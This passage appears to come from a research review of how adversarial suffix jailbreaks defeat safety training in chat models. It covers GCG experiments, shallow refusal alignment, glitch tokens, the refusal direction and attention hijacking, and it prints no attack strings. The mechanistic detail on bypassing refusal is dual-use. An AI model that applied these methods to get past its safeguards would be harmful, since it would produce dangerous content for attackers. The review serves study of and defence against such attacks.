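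*DeRAG* (2025) attacks retrieval systems, which look up documents for a language model to use. It reports that cutting the pool of tokens from 30,522 to 500 made the suffixes more fluent with a negligible effect on success. The typical probability of a token, measured with a model that predicts each token from its surroundings, rose about fivefold on two of the three datasets and about eightfold on the other. Much of the oddness was therefore unnecessary for that attack. However, a retrieval system has no safety training to get around, so the result is little evidence about whether rare tokens weaken refusal.

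### Which tokens matter

Geiping and colleagues found that some tokens recur often across their attacks on Llama 2. These include a piece of the marker that separates the user's turns from the model's, brackets, and a few under-trained tokens of the kind that Land and Bartolo looked for. If the choice of tokens made no difference, every token in the vocabulary would appear about equally often in successful suffixes.

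Geiping and colleagues suggest that unclosed brackets and pieces of the turn marker confuse the model about who wrote which part of the conversation. If so, these tokens work for a reason unrelated to rarity. The under-trained tokens are better evidence that rarity itself helps the attack, since they are distinguished by their rarity in training. But the researchers did not rerun the attacks without them, and they say they see no evidence that any of the strategies they identified is necessary. Some of the repetition may also come from GCG itself. Cardoso and colleagues found that its gradient estimate overrates certain common tokens and underrates others, mostly punctuation and formatting.

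Another approach is to remove tokens from a finished suffix, which Mu and colleagues tested on 50 harmful requests with three Llama 2 and Vicuna models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, they could remove 7.5% of a 30-token GCG suffix, or about two tokens. The largest cut shortened a suffix from 30 tokens to 18. The full suffixes succeeded 81% of the time and the shortened ones 78%, a difference within the margin of error.

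Redundant tokens fit the by-product explanation, since a token that contributes nothing can be arbitrarily strange. But most of the tokens did contribute, and a token can matter for its meaning or position as well as its rarity. It's also unclear whether the redundant tokens were the rare ones. Mu and colleagues say that punctuation and function words, which are very common, tended to matter least. Yet the median perplexity under GPT-2 fell by 24% with the shorter suffixes, from about 4,580 to 3,490. They didn't count bigrams, which might have explained the drop.

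Other suffixes are much more likely to fail when tokens are removed. In the experiments with target sentences, Cherepanova and Zou found that removing a single token made over 70% of the successful prompts fail, and removing all punctuation made 97% fail. They removed tokens at random and required the exact sentence, whereas Mu and colleagues chose which tokens to remove and restored them if the loss rose. This fragility shows that the search tuned the tokens to one another, but a natural prompt tuned as closely to an exact output might be just as fragile.

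*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) attributes the effect of a different set of nonsense tokens to their influence on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. If that is right, the attack doesn't depend on any visible property of the sequence, and its rarity would be a by-product. To confirm this, researchers would need to find natural-looking tokens with the same influence on attention and test whether they work equally well.

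### The missing experiment

A decisive test would compare natural and unnatural suffixes found under the same conditions, with the same models, requests and judge. The suffixes would also have to be the same length, because length alone affects success. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion report in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) that PRS worked best on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma with about 25 tokens. Longer suffixes were harder to optimise, and those of around 60 tokens often made the model answer an unrelated request.

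Compute and the number of candidates would also have to match, and matching one doesn't guarantee the other. If a filter rejects most proposed swaps, the search can run for the same number of steps but test far fewer suffixes on the model. The starting text matters too. When Cardoso and colleagues reran GCG from a fluent prompt and a random one, the fluent prompt gave the better result in 62% of cases, though they had picked these two as the best and worst of six.

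The best control would be a search under an equally tight constraint unrelated to naturalness. For example, one search could use only the 100,000 most common bigrams, out of about a billion possible pairs. The other could use the same list after replacing each token with another, according to a random one-to-one mapping of the vocabulary. Both searches would have the same number of permitted strings and the same possible swaps between them, but nearly all the pairs in the second would be rare. If rarity is a by-product, the two should succeed equally often. If the search with rare pairs did better, both could be run again with harmless targets to find out why. An advantage only on harmful requests would suggest that rare strings weaken refusal, while an equal advantage on both would mean that they have a stronger effect on the model's output whatever the task.

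## Why would safety training fail on unfamiliar text?

If rare strings do weaken refusal, refusal must depend on the form of a request as well as its content. The usual explanation is mismatched generalisation, a term from *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Safety training uses a much smaller and more uniform set of examples than pretraining, so a model may be able to interpret inputs that its refusals don't cover.

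*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) gives language as an example. Safety training data are generally in English, but models can also process other languages and formats. A model might refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in translation, because it understands the other language but was never trained to refuse harmful requests in it.

Safety training can fail on unfamiliar text only if the model understands the text well enough to answer it and the training didn't cover text of that kind. This rules out random strings, which the model can't understand well enough to answer, and plain English requests, which the training covers.

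The explanation fits adversarial suffixes less well than translations. With a suffix, the harmful request stays in plain English, which safety training did cover, and only the string after it is unfamiliar. For the explanation to hold, the model's response must depend on the input as a whole, so that a strange ending can make a familiar request unfamiliar.

Wei and colleagues also described competing objectives, a failure in which a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. For example, a prompt might require the reply to begin with an affirmative phrase. GCG searches for suffixes that make the model begin this way. The suffixes may therefore work through competing objectives rather than because their text is strange.

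### A test with an artificial language

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial model's safety training covered, so Jain and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on invented data. Each input contained two task tokens and 15 to 25 text tokens generated by a formal grammar. The task tokens correspond roughly to the verb in a request and the text tokens to its object. Each task token stood for a fixed substitution of one token for another, and the correct output was the text after both substitutions.

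As in real requests, whether an input was harmful depended on the combination of task and text. Designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is not. In the artificial language, text from one part of the grammar was unsafe with eight of the ten task tokens used in safety training and safe with the other two. Text from another part was unsafe with two and safe with eight. The model had to refuse unsafe inputs by producing only a special "null" token.

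The vocabulary also had two task tokens that the researchers left out of safety training. Each had an exact synonym among the other ten, so an unsafe input with a held-out token meant the same as one the model had learned to refuse. The researchers tried three training methods. Supervised training teaches only the preferred output, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) and unlearning also push down the harmful one. These are the results at the higher of two learning rates:

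| Training method | Refused ordinary unsafe inputs | Complied with ordinary unsafe inputs | Complied when task tokens were held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 99.9% | 5.0% | 98.5% |
| DPO | 99.6% | 11.8% | 96.1% |
| Supervised | 99.8% | 51.6% | 100% |

The first two columns add up to more than 100%, so they can't both describe the model's unaided answers. Perhaps the researchers scored compliance token by token while giving the model the correct preceding tokens, which would inflate the last column too. Even so, this scoring method alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 5% or 12% to more than 96%. The result for supervised training is less clear, because compliance was already high.

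Refusal therefore failed to carry over from a word to its exact synonym. Jain and colleagues traced this to how safety training had changed the weights. The change acted mainly on unsafe inputs, and the successful jailbreaks barely triggered it, so the model processed them much like safe inputs. Using 500 natural-language instructions, they confirmed that safety training also separates safe from unsafe requests inside Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). However, the percentages above come only from the artificial language.

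This is good evidence about text that is common in pretraining but missing from safety training, but much weaker evidence about nonsense. The model had learned what the held-out tokens did before safety training, so a perplexity filter would have no basis for flagging them. The design may also exaggerate the failure. Nothing in the artificial data required the model to treat synonyms alike, whereas training on many translations encourages a large model to connect a word with its foreign equivalent, so its refusals may partly carry over to other languages.

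Two other attacks in the study are better tests of unusual combinations, because they used only task tokens that safety training had covered. One mixed text from the safe and unsafe parts of the grammar, and the model complied in 97% to 100% of cases. The other paired a safe task with an unsafe one, and it succeeded in 27% of cases after unlearning, 32% after DPO and 88% after supervised training. Jain and colleagues classify both attacks as competing objectives, but safety training apparently included neither kind of mixture, so both were also unfamiliar. If so, an unfamiliar combination of familiar tokens can defeat refusal, but how often depends heavily on the combination.

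### Harmful sentences from nonsense prompts

The nonsense prompts of Cherepanova and Zou, which make a chat model reproduce a chosen sentence, are closer to real suffixes. These are the shares of sentences for which their search found a prompt that worked:

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Corporate emails | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |
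| Vicuna, 7 billion | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |

On all four models, toxic sentences were easier to obtain than any of the harmless kinds. Cherepanova and Zou take this to suggest a "lack of alignment for out-of-distribution prompts", meaning that safety training has no effect when the input looks nothing like the training examples.

The comparison doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the four sets differ in more than harmfulness, and the toxic sentences may have been easier targets for other reasons. Length made a large difference. For sentences of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 71% of the time on the smaller Llama 2 and 91% on the smaller Vicuna, but for sentences of more than 22 tokens the rates were below 10% and 20%. Predictability seems to matter too. The toxic and Wikipedia sets had the lowest average perplexity, and the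 search succeeded on random strings less than 3% of the time.

Suppose that without safety training the search would have succeeded on 80% of the toxic sentences (an invented figure). Llama 2's 55% would then mean that safety training still gave considerable protection, even though toxic sentences remained easier than Wikipedia ones. Running the same search on the model before safety training would show whether toxic sentences had a larger advantage then.

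Vicuna is a rough point of comparison, since its developers fine-tuned it mainly for helpfulness and its defences are weak. If Llama 2's safety training had worked against nonsense prompts, the advantage of toxic over Wikipedia sentences should have been smaller on Llama 2 than on Vicuna. It was 15 percentage points on both smaller models, and on the larger ones it was 12 points for Llama 2 and 6 for Vicuna. These gaps give no sign that the safety training helped. But with 200 sentences in each group, each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The two model families also differ in other ways.

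Another of their experiments suggests that fine-tuning can make nonsense prompts less effective. Other researchers had trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou searched for nonsense prompts that would make the model produce each of 60 factual sentences about the books. They succeeded for 66% of the sentences on the original model and 36% on the one trained to forget. The training had made the sentences themselves less probable, which presumably makes them harder to elicit with any kind of prompt. Refusal training may have a weaker effect because it depends more on recognising a harmful request, which these prompts lacked.

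### Refusals in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes. They call this shallow safety alignment. If they are right, a jailbreak suffix may need to control only the beginning of the reply, whereas Cherepanova and Zou's prompts had to control an entire sentence.

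Given 330 harmful instructions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then gave the base model, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal to continue. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without these words and to between 2% and 16% with them, depending on the phrase. For the 7-billion-parameter base model of Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. People who write "I cannot" rarely go on to give instructions, and a base model has already learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

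To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the base and chat models token by token on harmful answers. At each position they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

D = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, D was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

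One can write the probability of a harmful answer as a product:

P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest | request, first token)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by making the model almost never start one. The model would still finish one if something else supplied the start. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model produced harmful content in 42% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57%.

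The proposed explanation differs for each of the main training methods. When people write example answers, they don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful start that could be penalised.

GCG succeeded on 36.5% of the same instructions, somewhat less than the success rate with five supplied tokens. The suffix's effect on the opening of the answer could therefore be enough to explain its success. The comparison is loose, because the supplied tokens came from actual harmful answers, while GCG optimizes for a stock affirmative phrase.

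An attacker can make a model fail without unfamiliar input by supplying the start of its answer in ordinary text. But shallow training is compatible with mismatched generalisation. Mismatched generalisation could explain why a strange suffix prevents the usual opening refusal, and shallow training could explain why the model seldom recovers afterwards.

Qi and colleagues also tried to make the training deeper. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples of refusals, some of which followed a harmful start of up to 100 tokens. They mixed these with harmless instructions and the model's original answers to them. The rate of harmful answers after a supplied start fell below 5%. GCG's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same instructions and from 65.6% to 19.0% on a second set. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's answers beat those of a reference model 49.5% of the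 time, down from 51.8% before the fine-tuning.

The new examples contained odd outputs (a harmful start that breaks off into a refusal) but no nonsense inputs. Teaching the model to recover from a harmful start was enough to stop at least half of the GCG attacks that had worked before. So at least some of the weakness has little to do with how the model reads unfamiliar text. But GCG's standard objective targets only the opening of the reply, and an attack designed for the deeper training might do better.

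### Do the suffixes mean something to the model?

Some researchers suspect that a suffix means something to the model, even though people can't read it. The explanation so far has treated it as noise that happens to disable refusal. Cherepanova and Zou found signs of meaning in their prompts. On average, two of a prompt's 20 tokens came from the target sentence. Prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki", although the word appeared in none of those sentences.

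Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested the idea on harmless tasks. For each natural text they searched for a nonsense string that two open models of 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Vicuna, could translate back into the original. The search began with the text's own words in random order, with exclamation marks mixed in. The researchers then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, along with questions in plain English. Some questions were about invented entities, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple maths problems. The average scores of the five models were:

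| Form of the text | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised nonsense | 80% | 54% |

The optimised strings worked much better than the shuffled text they started from, and they also worked on models that were not used in the search. The models evidently extracted information from strings that people would find unreadable.

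Much of this information probably came from ordinary words. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the strings inevitably keep tokens from the original text, and performance was much worse when they excluded those tokens. When they removed tokens one at a time, removing those from the original text generally changed Llama 3's internal state the most. They conclude that models filter out the noise and piece the keywords together.

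They also fine-tuned three base models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on 1,000 examples with nonsense versions of the original instructions. These models' answers were about as good as those of models trained on the natural instructions, winning between 47% and 52% of comparisons. On a separate set of question-answering tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 75% after training on nonsense instructions, 76% after natural ones and 63% after random tokens. The differences were much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter version (55%, 56% and 50%), which suggests that it learned mostly from the answers rather than the instructions.

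A jailbreak suffix has a different job. Duan and colleagues' strings had to carry the content of a text, while a suffix follows a request that is already readable. If a suffix has a meaning, it more likely concerns how to answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested this by deriving suffixes from harmless data. They took 1,000 ordinary prompts, had a model rewrite the answers either as poems or as point-by-point lists, and removed anything harmful. They then searched for one suffix per style that would make a model answer in that style. Finally, they added these suffixes to 500 harmless and 520 harmful requests. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results:

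| Model and suffix | Harmless requests answered in the style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion), poem | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), list | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral (7 billion), poem | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Mistral (7 billion), list | 88.4% | 88.3% |

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't easily explain the two results for Llama 2. The same method produced both suffixes, and they changed the style of harmless answers about equally well, yet only the list suffix got past the model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues didn't report how rare the strings were, and they tested just one per style. But unless the poem suffix was far more natural, a strange string isn't enough to get past refusals, and its effect on the reply matters too.

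Shallow safety training may explain why fine-tuning on lists weakens refusals so much. A numbered list starts with "1." and goes straight to the content, leaving no place for the stock refusal, while a poem has no such fixed beginning. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their fine-tuning results fit it. After training on 1,000 harmless answers in list form, GPT-4o complied with 72.7% of harmful requests, compared with 4.9% after training on poems and 0.5% after training on a random selection of harmless answers. Neither the lists nor the poems involved strange strings, so ordinary text in the wrong format can weaken safety training in much the same way.

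They also did the reverse, deriving suffixes from harmful data and testing them on harmless requests. Their best text suffix succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests to Llama 2, about the same as the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes (76.7%). What appears to be the same suffix made the model answer 78.6% of harmless requests in bullet points. The researchers admit that not every suffix recognisably affected style, and they don't say what proportion did.

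Some of Zhao and colleagues' most striking results don't apply to text. A model receives each token as an embedding, a series of numbers learned in training, and they also optimised such numbers directly. In this form, the list suffix succeeded on 99.4% of harmful requests to Llama 2, but the numbers need not correspond to any token, so nobody could type it. The first version of the work, *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!* (2024), tested the poem and list suffixes only in this form. The results in the table above, which use real tokens, came later.

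The two views conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Mismatched generalisation occurs only if a model understands inputs that its safety training didn't cover, and Duan and colleagues found that models can understand some very odd inputs. A suffix could therefore work as a request for a list and also be text that safety training didn't cover.

They do differ on whether the strange form contributes anything. If a suffix works because it acts as a request for a list, a plain English request for a list should work about as well, and an attacker could replace the suffix with a fluent sentence that a fluency filter would not catch. If the strange form is what weakens refusal, the plain request should fail. One could test this by first checking that the suffix and the plain request produce lists equally often on harmless requests, then adding each to the same harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues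 compared their suffixes with other suffixes, but not with plain requests for lists.

### Glitch tokens

Individual tokens can be unfamiliar too, such as the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo looked for, also known as glitch tokens. A token's embedding starts out as more or less arbitrary numbers, which training adjusts when the token appears in the text. A glitch token's embedding gets few useful adjustments, so it gives the model little information about what the token stands for or how to spell it.

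A rare combination of common tokens differs from a glitch token because the model has seen each token millions of times and has a good embedding for it, but has not seen the tokens in this order. The model may still be able to work out what they mean together, as Duan and colleagues' models did with jumbled words. It can work out much less from a glitch token, because the token itself carries hardly any information.

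Recent models still have trouble with individual tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabulary, and called a token a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. By this standard, 22,026 tokens (17%) were glitches in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 29,451 (12%) in Qwen3.8-27B. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, the paper only cites reports by others, including, for GPT-6, a developer forum.

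The total of 22,026 for Llama 3.1 is about 40 times the 556 under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3. The difference seems to come mainly from a much broader definition. A model can know a word well and still miscount its letters, so most of the 22,026 tokens, about a sixth of the vocabulary, are probably not glitch tokens in the older sense of having barely trained embeddings.

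One of the Qwen examples suggests how a token can end up with little training. Byte-pair encoding creates the fragment "rastructure" as a step toward building "Infrastructure", and the fragment stays in the vocabulary as its own token. In real text, those letters almost always appear as part of the longer token, so the model is rarely trained on the fragment alone.

The remedies also differ. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, which fixed 85% of them on average across ten models and broke no normal tokens. This works because a developer can test every token in advance, but nobody can test every combination of tokens. Replacing glitch tokens also wouldn't stop a suffix made of common tokens.

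### Teaching models to refuse despite nonsense

If safety training fails because it doesn't cover nonsense, developers could attach nonsense strings to harmful requests and train the model to refuse them. Boreiko and colleagues suspected that Meta had done something like this for the Llama 3 models, though their later results no longer support that suspicion.

Another experiment by Duan and colleagues gives some reason to think that such training could carry over to new strings. They fine-tuned four versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on maths problems, then tested them on 654 new problems written as optimised nonsense. Average accuracy was 31.8% when the training problems were also optimised nonsense, 20.6% when they were in natural language, and 11.9% when they were replaced with random tokens.

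The experiment didn't involve refusal, and reading garbled text better could make a model either more or less safe. A model that understands a garbled harmful request is better able to refuse it, but also to answer it. The new strings also came from the same search as the training strings. A different attack might produce other kinds of strings, and the training would help less with those.

If the training data contains nonsense only next to harmful requests, the model could learn to refuse anything that contains nonsense, because that is the easiest rule to learn. It would then act as a fluency filter itself. An attacker could get around it with more natural suffixes, and it would refuse users who paste in garbled but harmless text. To avoid this, developers would have to include harmless requests with the same kinds of strings and train the model to answer them normally.

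To measure the effect, researchers would have to search for new suffixes against the retrained model. Many suffixes are so closely tuned to one model that testing only the old ones could make almost any change look like a success. Removing one token broke most of Cherepanova and Zou's prompts, and a small change to the model's weights might well do the same without making the model any harder to attack.

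## What does a suffix do inside the model?

An adversarial suffix sits between the harmful request and the reply, so it has to act on the information passing between them. Anyone with an open model's parameters can record its internal computation and change parts of it. Researchers have used this access to trace how much each part of the prompt influences the start of the reply and whether the model's activations still point towards refusal.

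### Attention

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the token's state, and updates the list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

where s(i, j) is a score for how relevant j is to i, and the sum runs over all tokens up to and including i. The token then takes in Σ a(i, j) v(j), where v(j) is the information that token j supplies. Each layer does several such calculations side by side, in units called attention heads.

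The attention weights add up to 1, so when a suffix gains attention, other tokens lose it. For illustration, suppose the exponentials for the request add up to 8 and those for everything else add up to 2. The request then gets 80% of the attention. If a suffix adds 30, the request's share falls to 20%, even though its scores haven't changed.

Information also flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The request comes before the suffix, so the request's tokens have the same states they would have without the suffix. The suffix can affect only what comes after it.

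A chat model's template adds a few tokens after the user's message to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model predicts the first word of its reply from its state at the last of these tokens. Because the tokens are the same in every conversation, any information that distinguishes a dangerous request from a harmless one has to reach them through attention.

### The refusal direction

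Refusal leaves a fairly simple trace in the states of these template tokens. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The refusal direction is the difference between the average states:

r = (average state after harmful instructions) − (average state after harmless instructions)

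If a state had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), r would be (4, 0), and the first number alone would separate the two kinds of instruction. Real states have many more numbers, and the calculation gives a different r for each layer and template token. The team kept the r that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

They then changed the states while the models were running. When they removed the component along r from every token in every layer, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added r, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga. The direction therefore helps cause refusal.

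Refusal evidently depends on more than this one direction, however. When the team permanently altered the models so that they could no longer represent r, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its standard system prompt, but to only 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

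They ran the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on 128 harmful requests, giving it each request alone, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They then measured how closely the last token's state aligned with this direction, r. The alignment was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes, but the optimised suffix reduced it to about the level seen with harmless instructions.

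In the same study, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request. Adding the optimised suffix shifted much of their attention to it and sharply reduced their contribution to refusal.

The random suffixes are an important control, because any added text takes some attention from the request. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) provides another control by adding harmless text to the end of jailbreak prompts. It tested a detector that recognises harmful prompts from the last token's state in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Fifty extra tokens lowered the detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) by 1.3 points, and 200 tokens by 4.8. Added length weakens the signal only slightly, so a short suffix that removes most of it must be doing something more specific.

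### How the suffix crowds out the request

Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix on one small model. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif combined harmful requests with the 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 mentioned earlier, making nearly 900,000 prompts, or about 750 per suffix. Many of the suffixes are closely related, because they came from 300 optimisation runs and include strings saved partway through.

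Ben-Tov and colleagues used two kinds of intervention to find which connections the attack depends on. In knockout tests, they blocked attention between two parts of the prompt and left the rest of the computation alone. If the attack then failed, it depended on that connection. In patching tests, they copied states from one run of the model into another and checked whether the outcome changed. The tests showed that the attack depends critically on information flowing from the suffix to the final template tokens. They call this mechanism shallow, which fits the finding of Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply.

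They then measured how much of what the template tokens take in comes from each part of the prompt. Attention weights alone can mislead, because a token may receive a large weight but supply very little information. Their dominance score takes both into account. A simplified version, with y for everything a template token takes in and y(suffix) for the share that comes from the suffix, is

dominance = (y(suffix) · y) / (y · y)

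where the dot stands for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. If y is (10, 0), and the suffix supplies (9, 1) and the request (1, −1), the suffix has a dominance of 0.9 and the request 0.1.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six types of suffix, including random words and plain natural text. They found that GCG suffixes dominated what the template tokens took in, while the harmful request contributed less. They describe this dominance as irregularly strong and call it hijacking. Suffixes that dominated more also tended to work on a wider range of requests.

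This correlation alone does not show that dominance helps the attack succeed, but the team also changed the dominance and observed the effect. When they favoured it in the search for suffixes, the suffixes worked on up to five times as many requests in some cases, with no extra computation. When they weakened it in the running model, the attack's success fell by at least half, with little harm to the model's ordinary performance. Dominance therefore contributes to the attack, at least on the models they tested, though some attacks still worked after they weakened it.

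### Attention sinks

Attention sinks may explain how a short string can take so much attention. A sink is a token that receives far more attention than its meaning justifies. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that language models, including small ones, give a large share of attention to the first token of a text even when that token has no particular meaning, and that this pattern develops during pretraining. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

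*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Strengthening the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. If these are relative changes, as a rise above 100% must be, an attack that succeeded 10% of the time would succeed about 38% of the time after the largest increase and less than 2% after the largest decrease. Typical effects were smaller, but the general pattern held for several models and several kinds of suffix attack.

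In the study, each sink token slightly shifts the states of later tokens along the refusal direction, and these shifts add up over the layers until the states no longer point towards refusal.

A suffix could therefore weaken refusal in two ways. It could take attention from the request, leaving the template tokens with too little information about the harm. It could also add information that counts against refusal, which might work even if the template tokens still received plenty of information about the harm. Strengthening a sink probably increases both effects, so the 276% doesn't show how much each contributes. An experiment could separate them by leaving attention to the suffix unchanged and removing only the part of the suffix's contribution that lies along the refusal direction.

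Attention sinks normally form near the start of a text, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), so sinks at the end of a prompt are unusual. The survey reports that backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, work when the trigger is at the start, where the sinks are, and fail when it is in the middle or at the end. An attacker who searches for a suffix can instead look for tokens that become sinks at the end of the prompt. Those tokens may not work on every model, because different model designs may produce sinks through different internal circuits, according to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026).

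### Does the model still detect the harm?

If a suffix removes the signal for refusal, the model may still represent the request as harmful, but published results disagree on this. Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adversarial suffixes did not significantly change a model's representation of harmfulness. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that some harmful features persist during jailbreaks. But *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken the model's representation of the prompt as harmful.

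Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers examine different tokens. A suffix can't change the model's states at the request's tokens, which come before it, so any sign of harm there remains. That sign can disappear at the template tokens, which come after the suffix. Results from the request's tokens and from the last token could therefore differ and both be right.

The "harmfulness" and "refusal" directions are also hard to separate, because researchers usually calculate both from much the same contrast, between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

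### Which suffixes work on new requests

The largest study of these internal changes is *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful questions, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They then tried every suffix on the 99 questions it was not made for, or 990,000 combinations per model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged the answers and agreed with human graders in 98.65% of the cases checked.

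A suffix made for one question worked only slightly better on questions with similar meanings. Similarity of meaning explained at most 5% of the variation in success, and practically none for Vicuna.

Three measurements of the model's internal state did much better:

- Refusal connectivity is the strength of the refusal direction for the question alone.
- Suffix push is the amount by which the suffix reduces that strength.
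- Orthogonal shift is the size of every other change the suffix makes, at right angles to the refusal direction.

In symbols, if a is the state without the suffix and a′ the state with it, the push is (a · r) − (a′ · r). Ball and colleagues used all three measurements together to predict whether a suffix would work on a new question:

| Measurement | Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | Vicuna (13 billion) | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) |
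|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Each number is the change in the log-odds of success when a measurement rises by one standard deviation. For Qwen, 3.05 means the odds go up by a factor of about 21, which would turn a 1% chance into about 18%. For Llama 3.2, the odds go up by a factor of only about 3.

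Suffix push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the question mattered more. Vicuna's questions varied most in refusal connectivity, and it answers some harmful questions without any suffix. Orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, and its sign differed between models. Together, the measurements and their interactions explained 50% to 69% of the variation on three models but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

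The result for suffix push follows partly from how the direction is chosen. Arditi's method picks the direction that best controls refusal, so a suffix that stops a model from refusing will usually have reduced the model's activation along that direction. Suffix push describes the state of a model that is about to comply, but not how the suffix produced that state. The attention studies address that question, and checking whether dominance predicts suffix push across these 10,000 suffixes could connect the two.

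Ball and colleagues tested whether suffix push is a useful goal by changing GCG's objective to reward it. They ran the new search on 20 questions with Llama 3.2. At the best of six settings, the share of question and suffix combinations that worked rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, while two settings lowered it to about 1%. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised success from 1.5% to 2.7% at best, in a test with only a twentieth as many combinations. They also reworded questions to make them more or less aligned with the refusal direction. More aligned versions were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2). These gains and correlations go in the predicted direction but are much smaller than the regression might suggest.

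The four models all date from 2024 or earlier, and suffixes work better on some models than on others. In the same study, suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than the reverse, and transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 was so rare that no predictor reached statistical significance. *AttnGCG* (2024), an attack that deliberately shifts attention, transferred poorly to GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found GCG ineffective on both models it examined, one Gemma and one Llama, and had to use suffixes from another collection. Studies of successful suffixes use models on which suffixes succeed, so their findings may not apply to models that resist them.

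### Attacks placed before the request

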